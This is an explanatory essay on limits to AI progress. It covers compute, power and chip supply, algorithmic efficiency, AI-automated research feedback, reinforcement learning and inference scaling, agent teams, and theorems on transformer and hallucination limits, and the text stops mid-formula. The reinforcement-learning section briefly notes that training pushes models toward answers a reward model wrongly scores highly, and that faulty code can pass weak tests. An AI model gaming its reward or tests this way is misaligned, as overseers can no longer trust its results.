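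In a 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI estimated how much computing synthetic text would require if it worked broadly. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a successor trained with ten times the computing takes 60ND and needs 3.16D tokens. Writing a token normally takes about 2N operations. If the older model reasons at length and uses ten times as many, producing the new training set takes 10 × 2N × 3.16D, or about 63ND. Synthetic text would therefore roughly double the computing needed, which would delay a developer whose training runs grow fivefold a year by about five months. The calculation assumes that ten times the reasoning makes a model's text as good as that of a model with ten times the training. Epoch called this very speculative, and at the time nobody had shown it to work in pretraining at the frontier.

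### Chips, power and money

The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If the largest training run of 2026 uses 5 × 10^26 operations, about 25 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, fivefold annual growth would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10^27 operations after one year, 1.25 × 10^28 after two, 6.25 × 10^28 after three and about 3 × 10^29 after four.

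Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each supply would allow in 2030:

| Supply | Largest run in 2030 (operations) | Room for 3 × 10^29 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | Only at the very top of the range |
| Power across several US sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | Near the middle |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Yes, below the central estimate of 9 × 10^29 |
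| Text, images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Yes, but the range is extremely wide |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Yes |

Overall, Epoch thought a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations was feasible, slightly less than the projection requires. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the second. If developers trained only on text, text would run out first, because the projection passes the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens, enough for about 5 × 10^28 operations, during its third year. So a developer on this path needs images, video or synthetic text to work reasonably well as training data before it needs the last few gigawatts of power.

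The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 chips that drew 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. A run of 3 × 10^29 operations would need almost 9 gigawatts, more than Epoch expected any single site to have.

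The record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It also reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, and that Meta's Prometheus site held it in May 2026 with the equivalent of 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The projected training run needs about 30 million, by Epoch's 2024 conversion. At the recent pace, a single site would reach that in about three years, but the plans Epoch could see in June 2026 were for slower growth. The largest was Meta's Hyperion, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, when the trend would give about 5 million. Some of the shortfall may come from sites that Epoch had not yet found.

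In 2024 the main limits on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers had sold nearly all of that memory until 2026, and one forecast was that its output would grow 45% a year. Epoch AI expected that each year the number of chips would grow by 30% to 100% and each chip would become 44% faster, so total computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so packaging and memory have not held production below the forecast.

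If chip supply grew 2.5-fold a year and the largest training run fivefold, then over four years supply would grow 39-fold and the largest run 625-fold. That run would need 16 times its present share of the world's computing, or would have to last much longer. This is possible for a while. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other work. A company can also outbid others for chips, and Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But the largest run would then leave fewer chips for experiments and paying customers, and Epoch found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

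Money is less likely to run out first. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow that same quarter, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings. Computing infrastructure had doubled its share of the US economy to 1.4%. Three more doublings would take it to 11%, so this growth must slow at some point unless AI greatly enlarges the economy.

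Power therefore still looks like the first physical limit on the largest runs, though money can partly remove it. Epoch estimated that the infrastructure to power a run in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as its chips, and builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years. Grid power takes longer, because a new transmission line takes about ten years and new plants have recently waited five years for a connection. Local opposition can also stop projects, and Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Spreading a run over several sites avoids the worst of these problems, and Epoch found that the network links should be affordable.

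### How fast new ideas arrive

Researchers use algorithmic efficiency to measure how much new ideas improve training. If a model needed 100 units of computing last year and a developer can now match it with 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. To estimate the yearly rate, researchers choose a level of performance and track the least computing needed to reach it, or fit a curve to many models of different sizes and dates. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

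Other estimates depend heavily on what the researchers count. Ho and colleagues (2024) found about threefold a year for pretraining, while Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. For the whole recipe, including post-training, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) got 3.5-fold and Ho (2026) got tenfold. The highest figures, 16- to 60-fold, come from Aaron Scher, who asked how much less computing a developer needs to match an ability that another model already has. Developers who are catching up can copy known methods and use distillation, so they improve much faster than the leader.

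The top of that range can't describe lasting progress at the frontier. Sixtyfold gains each year would compound to a factor of 13 million in four years, enough to reproduce a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run on one H100 in about a day. A range of threefold to tenfold a year is more useful for forecasting the best models, though it is still uncertain because developers have published little about their computing since 2024.

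If new methods help mostly in large training runs, as Gundlach's result suggests, then some of the gains credited to better ideas come from having more chips, and a chip shortage would slow progress from both. Ideas also overlap with data, since much of the gain credited to them may come from better filtering and better training examples.

A rough calculation shows how much a shortage would matter. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing, and they treat better algorithms as equivalent to more computing. If the computing used in training runs grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, the index gains 6.5 × ln 15, or about 18 points a year. If training runs grow only as fast as chip supply, it gains about 13. If they stop growing, it still gains about 7, provided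 that algorithms keep improving at the same rate without larger runs to test new ideas in. Either slowdown, if it lasted, would count as a plateau on this index, although the index would still be rising.

### Whether AI can supply the ideas

In most industries, new ideas get harder to find over time, so steady progress takes more and more researchers. AI could offset this by doing the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked under what conditions this feedback would be strong enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

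Their test combines three quantities. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the 6.5 above, which means that a one-point gain on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The third is how much more productive research becomes when the model improves by one point. If that increase is above 15%, each gain produces a larger one and progress accelerates by itself. If it is lower, the effect fades.

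One estimate is that each additional point raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not show that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points gives a factor of about four.

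That number could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same factor, because research needs chips as well as people. If labour counts for a third of research effort, roughly salaries' share of training costs in one estimate, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point. The loop would then be about five times too weak to sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on the same model and concludes that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

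However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became far more useful. If the last eight of the 16 points had brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. A note by two of the paper's authors (METR, 2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

The use of AI in research has almost certainly grown, judging by the companies' own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots that supplied short snippets to agents that write entire files, and *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5%. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher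 spending roughly $600 a day on coding agents by late August, which would be about $150,000 over a working year.

But code and spending are inputs to research. If OpenAI needed 100 times as much computing for its agents to keep progress on the same path, that would be a sign of diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Anthropic, which compared decisions that people and models made during AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. However, choosing a good next step is only part of making a discovery.

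A loop too weak to sustain itself still adds to progress, so the threshold matters less to the question of a plateau than the debate about an "intelligence explosion" suggests. At 9% against a threshold of 15%, each gain from other sources brings a further 0.6 of a gain, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. On Naam's figures the total is only 1.1 to 1.25 times. AI could make up for a considerable slowdown in chips or staff in the first case, but its effect would barely be noticeable in the second.

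Either total would shrink if research hit a bottleneck. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency then roughly doubles, but it can't rise much further until AI improves the other part as well. AI researchers might also have to wait for chips to run experiments on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing at four leading developers, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

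Economic growth could loosen some of these limits by paying for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated, and growth becomes explosive within six years. The result depends on full automation, which no developer has yet shown. Developers' progress towards it would be easier to judge if they published the share of their research budgets spent on running AI models, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this.

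## Gains from reasoning training and from more computing per answer

A company that can't afford a much larger base model can train its existing model to reason, or let it work longer on each answer. Both methods have produced large gains, as the gap in test scores between GPT-4o and o3 showed. But each further gain usually takes several times as much computing as the last, and the gains are largest on tasks where software can check the result. Newer models keep improving with amounts of computing at which older ones had stopped, so a limit measured on one generation may not hold for the next.

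### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a small run of reasoning training, in which software marks the model's answers. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems. Over 200 steps it wrote about 1.6 million answers, and each problem came up about twice.

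Their training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same problem. Suppose a right answer gets 1 point, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before some rescaling. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens 85% of the time when the model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and 98% of the time when the chance is 0.1%.

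This suits mathematics and code because a checker costs little to run and gives the same result every time. Nobody could pay doctors to mark 1.6 million medical consultations, so a developer would have to rely on a reward model, and training would push the chat model towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Automatic checks also miss errors, since bad reasoning can end in the right number and faulty code can pass weak tests. But a programmer can usually fix a weak test, while correcting a reward model's mistakes is much harder.

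It is less clear how far the benefits spread. Cheng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not its performance on every other task. A higher mathematics score is therefore poor evidence that a model gives better legal advice.

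### Whether the training adds ability

To find out whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new, researchers measure success within k attempts, or pass@k. This is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success on each try (p = 0.01) has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (k = 100).

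In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning the trained models used. They concluded that the training made existing ability easier to draw out without adding to it.

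A made-up example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1%. Training raises the first chance to 90% but lowers the second to zero. On a single try, the average success rate rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 100 tries at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 63% chance of solving the second, for an average of 82%. The trained model averages only 50% because it never solves the second.

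When a base model solves a problem with a short numerical answer only after many tries, the success may be a lucky guess. A program that picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random has a 63% chance of hitting the right one within 100 tries. A user would also need some way to tell which of the model's answers was right.

Longer training has given different results. According to Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that it could widen the range of problems a model solves. In Cheng and colleagues' own runs, training most often raised the success rate on one try but lowered it within 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task at which the base model rarely succeeded, training raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

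Cheng and colleagues also compared how the base and trained models solved 240 questions, using 16 answers per question from each. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average against 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may still be within the base model's ability, because a strategy it uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time.

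Even if training widens a model's coverage, the model may not have learned anything new. If a base model solves a problem once in 2,000 tries on average, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries. If training makes the model use the same strategy ten times as often, that chance rises to over 99%. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow coverage.

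In practice the distinction matters less as p gets smaller. Nobody could use a strategy that appears once in a billion attempts, so training that made it common would give users a new ability. The need for occasional success during training is a more important limit. But success on easier problems might raise the chance of success on harder ones enough for training to continue on those, and a better base model would also raise that chance. How far this can go is unknown. Cheng and colleagues used short runs on models of 12 and 14 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the much larger runs at leading companies.

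### How the returns to training diminish

The best-known attempt to predict these gains comes from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate as computing grew, because it proved more stable than the power laws researchers use for pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, puts the work behind the fit at more than 400,000 hours of chip time and gives the formula as:

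R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after training with computing C, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For illustration, take a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, B = 1 and M = 10,000 chip-hours:

| Chip-hours of training | Success rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
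|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | – |
| 10,000 | 40% | 16 points |
| 100,000 | 56% | 16 points |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 3 points |

The first three rows could be mistaken for steady progress without a limit. Cheng and colleagues fitted both S-shaped curves and curves that are straight on a logarithmic scale, and found that how well the curves predicted later training varied with the training mix and the subject. A developer who sees only the middle of the curve can easily misjudge where it will flatten.

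A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the curve had to flatten somewhere, and the flattening alone doesn't show that the method is nearing its limits. The level at which it flattens is more informative, but it applies to one model, one training recipe and one kind of problem. Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection they trained on. The survey reports that a larger model in their study overtook a smaller one with only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computing. So a better base model can raise that level, and a developer can also move on to harder problems, which will have a new curve.

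### How much longer answers help

The most detailed public study of computing per answer is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They gave the models far more tokens per attempt than testers usually allow. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if it kept repeating itself.

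Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five, it was told whether each submission was right, and in the other five, it was told only that the software had saved its answer. Either way, one right submission was enough for credit. The table gives the average gain over the usual token budget. Because the budgets grew by very different factors, the last column converts each gain to a gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

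| Test | Subject | Usual budget (upper end) | Budget in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
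| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the limit. The gain was only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by only 37%, which is why the conversion matters. HealthBench is the clearest case of levelling off. All six models had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

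McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the HealthBench result may reflect missing medical knowledge, a grading model that could not recognise better answers, or an unsuitable test set-up. Their other results suggest that the models also have trouble choosing between answers. When they split the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of tasks on which at least one answer beat the median score rose from 50% to 78%. The models could often produce a better answer but did not reliably choose it, and they sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. More computing would help a patient only if the model, or someone else, could identify the best answer.

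On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while the later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. A test capped where the older models levelled off would have missed part of the newer models' advantage. But the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the average gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems, and the newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training. The pattern was also weaker when models were not told whether their submissions were right.

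The cybersecurity results, which cover a partly different set of models, agree with this. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more consistently.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 25 points when they were told whether they were right, but by only 9 points when they were not. A programmer with a good set of tests can provide this feedback, but someone asking for advice usually can't. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than 90% of unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept giving much the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens.

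### The cost of each further gain

If every tenfold increase in tokens adds 12 points, then adding 24 points takes a hundred times as many tokens. Toby Ord has criticised AI companies for charts that obscure this, because their horizontal axes are logarithmic and make a steep rise in computing look like steady progress. In one of his examples, halving a model's error takes a million times as much computing. If computing grew fivefold a year, a millionfold increase would take between eight and nine years.

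Cost matters more for answers than for training, because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but pays for a long answer every time someone asks for one. When OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematics problems in October 2026, the average budget was about three hours of its Pro-level computing per question, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #189*. That is a low price for a new theorem but far too much for summarizing an email.

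McFadyen and colleagues found only partial support for the common argument that any given ability gets cheaper with time. Newer models needed fewer output tokens to solve a task on four of the six tests in the study, but there was no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, where longer answers helped a great deal. Cheaper chips and smaller models can still lower the price of each token. So cost probably limits how often people can use a model's full ability more than it limits the ability itself.

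### Whether more agents bring depth or only speed

Developers can also use the computing to run many agents at once. Naam argues that adding agents mostly gets work done sooner and soon stops helping with harder problems. His view seems to conflict with OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours. But according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of the success to using many agents and the rest to the model. He said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, though OpenAI had not tried it.

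Several experiments support Naam. Understanding AI reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time. In *RoboTeam* (2026), a test of controlling robot arms, single agents and teams completed about the same number of tasks, but the teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the computing of a single agent only tied with it, at 73.9% of 134 simulated household tasks.

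Statistics explain much of this when the agents work separately and a checker keeps the best result. If their scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N) for large N. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 52 and a standard deviation of 12 for a small open model on one machine-learning task. With those figures, an exact calculation gives a best score of about 70 for ten agents, 82 for 100 and 90 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

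Agents that share their discoveries can do much better than this formula allows. The strongest evidence against Naam comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), which tested teams of agents on ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. On one game, a single agent succeeded 9.4% of the time, and a team of three succeeded 90% of the time. If the three had worked separately, at least one would have succeeded about 26% of the time. On another game, a single agent failed in all 64 trials, but a team of five succeeded 65% of the time. After 64 failures, a single agent's chance of success is probably below 5%, so five separate agents would be unlikely to succeed much more than 20% of the time.

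Wang and colleagues found something similar on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and writing fast code for chips. Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working alone on ten of the tasks. On a formal mathematics task, the best team scored 55 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19. But a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where they tried it, and worse than a single team of 64. So small teams can add depth, as Naam's critics would expect, but very large ones quickly run into the diminishing returns he describes.

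These successes depended on agents being able to tell whether they were making progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the feedback is less dependable, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. Kim and Liu (2026) compared 180 arrangements of agents in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* and found that teams improved results when a task split into independent parts and worsened them when each step depended on the one before. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports the gain as 81% on financial analysis and the loss as 39% to 70% on planning in Minecraft.

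Working faster can also let models solve problems that would otherwise take too long. According to Understanding AI, Ord estimates that n agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol work between n^0.5 and n^0.7 times as fast as one. If that held for 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, they would have worked 100 to 630 times as fast as a single agent. One agent would then have needed between one and six years, and nobody has shown that an agent can stay on task for that long.

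Ord's exponent describes current models and may rise. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI predicts that parallel work will become more valuable as tasks get longer. Epoch also argues, in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that forecasts need to include how quickly technology improves the ability to use more research effort at once. With an exponent of 0.9, 10,000 agents would be about 4,000 times as fast as one, so even a modest improvement in teamwork would make large groups much faster.

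## Proofs about what language models cannot do

Researchers have proved that certain idealised language models must fail at some tasks however large they become. People often cite these theorems as evidence of a permanent limit, because a new model can't overturn a proof as it can a measurement. Most of the theorems are sound, but they apply to systems that must answer at once, have a single layer, or may never admit that they don't know, and most of these conditions don't apply to today's chat models. The limits that still matter in practice concern facts that a model has never seen and can't look up, and problems that take a huge number of steps.

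### Answering at once and writing out steps

Nearly all chat models use a network design called the transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, a process called attention, and then does its own calculation. A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of this before it produces a token, whether the question is easy or hard.

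This fixed depth limits what the model can compute. TC⁰ is a small class of problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, using a reasonable number of simple counting gates. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in this class, even with ideal parameters, according to earlier work summarised in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results agree.

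Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰, but tracking five cups while somebody swaps them in pairs probably isn't, because a circuit seems to need more stages as the number of swaps grows. This result depends on an unproved conjecture that most experts accept.

A model that writes out its steps can record the arrangement after each swap and read it back before the next, so its own text serves as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps:

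| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can then solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | The five cups are probably out of reach |
| About log n | Little more, if anything | None known |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do | Following the five cups, which have 120 arrangements |
| About n² | Some problems about networks as well | Whether one-way streets connect two places |
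| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Whether a set of if-then rules is consistent |

The proof that written steps help works by setting a transformer's parameters so that each token it writes carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The hard part is getting the model to find the last place in its text where it wrote to a given memory cell. A second proof shows that an ordinary computer can reproduce t written steps on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² time. A transformer therefore can't use a moderate number of steps to solve a problem that an ordinary computer couldn't solve in a moderate amount of time.

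With no cap on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, so the limit on immediate answers does not carry over to reasoning models. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, and in practice errors can compound over a long chain of steps.

The remaining problem is how long this takes. If a street network takes 10,000 tokens to describe, n² is 100 million steps, and a model that writes 100 tokens a second would need about 12 days. But a model that can run code could write a short program and get the answer almost at once.

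### Chaining facts together

If a prompt states that John's mother is Helen and that Helen is a doctor, a reader can work out that John's mother is a doctor. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer can't reliably combine facts this way when the lists of facts are long enough.

The proof involves three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to name the profession of a particular person's mother. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can tell him the mother's name, but Faye doesn't know which name matters, so she has to describe her whole list. With n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and she needs n log₂ n bits to identify hers. If she sends fewer, two different lists will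 produce the same message, and Xavier will sometimes get the answer wrong.

In a transformer layer, attention carries the messages. Each of H attention heads reduces Faye's part of the prompt to d + 1 numbers of p bits each, so the messages total only H(d + 1)p bits. If this is R bits less than n log₂ n, the layer will be wrong with a probability of at least R / (3n log₂ n), averaged over all possible lists and questions.

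These numbers are large for real models. Each layer of GPT-3 had 96 heads, with 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits per number, a layer can pass on 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, so the theorem applies only when the prompt covers more than about 14,000 people. At 20,000 people, the minimum error rate it proves is only about 10%, and that minimum never exceeds a third, however many people the prompt covers.

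Real models also have many layers, while the theorem covers only one. Peng and colleagues point out that, if the answer has to appear at the last token, their reasoning rules out even a simple lookup, such as a prompt that lists many people's birthplaces and then asks where Einstein was born. Chat models do this routinely, so the theorem is a poor guide to what they can do.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument by treating each layer as another round of messages. A model with L layers can chain L functions only if its width grows as a power of the prompt's length, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory. This restricts models that answer immediately, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. But the result describes a rate of growth, so a developer can't use it to predict whether an 80-layer model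 will manage a chain of five facts.

Another result by Peng and colleagues applies to transformers with any fixed number of layers, but it rests on a conjecture. It covers problems such as finding a series of permitted moves from a start to a goal. The researchers call such results "mere warnings", because the results apply only beyond some unknown size and only when the chain of steps is longer than roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length. The theorem doesn't rule out multiplication, which is in TC⁰, although they give it as an example of an affected calculation. Every problem the theorem covers is solvable in polynomial time, so a transformer that writes out enough steps can solve it too.

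Writing out steps also lets the model answer the question about John's mother. Once it has written "Helen", it only needs to look up her job. For long chains of facts, Peng and colleagues prove that the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least as fast as √(n/Hdp). With the constant from their proof and the GPT-3 figures, this lower bound stays below one step until n reaches about two billion.

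### Questions built to defeat every model

Researchers call a plausible false statement from a model a hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no model can avoid them entirely. They adapted an argument that Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list every model at every stage of its training, along with every possible question, and then define the truth so that it contradicts each model once:

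| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | yes | yes |

The correct answers are the opposite of the bold ones, so every model is wrong at least once. If questions can have more than two possible answers, one can make the correct answer to question k differ from the answers of all the first k models. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every question after it.

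The proof holds for any network design and any amount of training, but it relies on a made-up truth designed to contradict the program being tested. Ordinary facts, such as the boiling point of water, aren't designed that way. The proof also uses nothing specific to neural networks, so it can't show that language models are worse than other software. Xu and colleagues list some natural problems that today's models can't always solve, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. But for n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion strings, so writing them all out would take anyone a long time.

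They concede that their theorem is "inapplicable" when a model gets outside knowledge, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. The first exemption covers only systems that receive information about what is true, for example from a database, a measurement or a person who checks the answer. A model with a calculator is a larger program, so the theorem still applies to it.

The theorem also doesn't show how often a user would see an error. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers that every model gets wrong on infinitely many questions, but argues that the errors can still be extremely rare. For example, a model that was wrong only about questions longer than a novel would be wrong infinitely often, but hardly anyone would notice. No existing model is known to be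 close to that accurate.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave the first statistical bound on how often language models hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

The main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. The bound uses a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird she sees will be of a species that wasn't among those 100 sightings.

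In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. A base model imitates its training text, which usually includes a date, so the model gives one too, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It should therefore be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Of 1,000 mentions, 200 could be of people who appear once and the other 800 of just 40 celebrities. The estimate also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people will see more errors.

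The exact theorem puts the error rate, with at least 99% probability, at no less than:

s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

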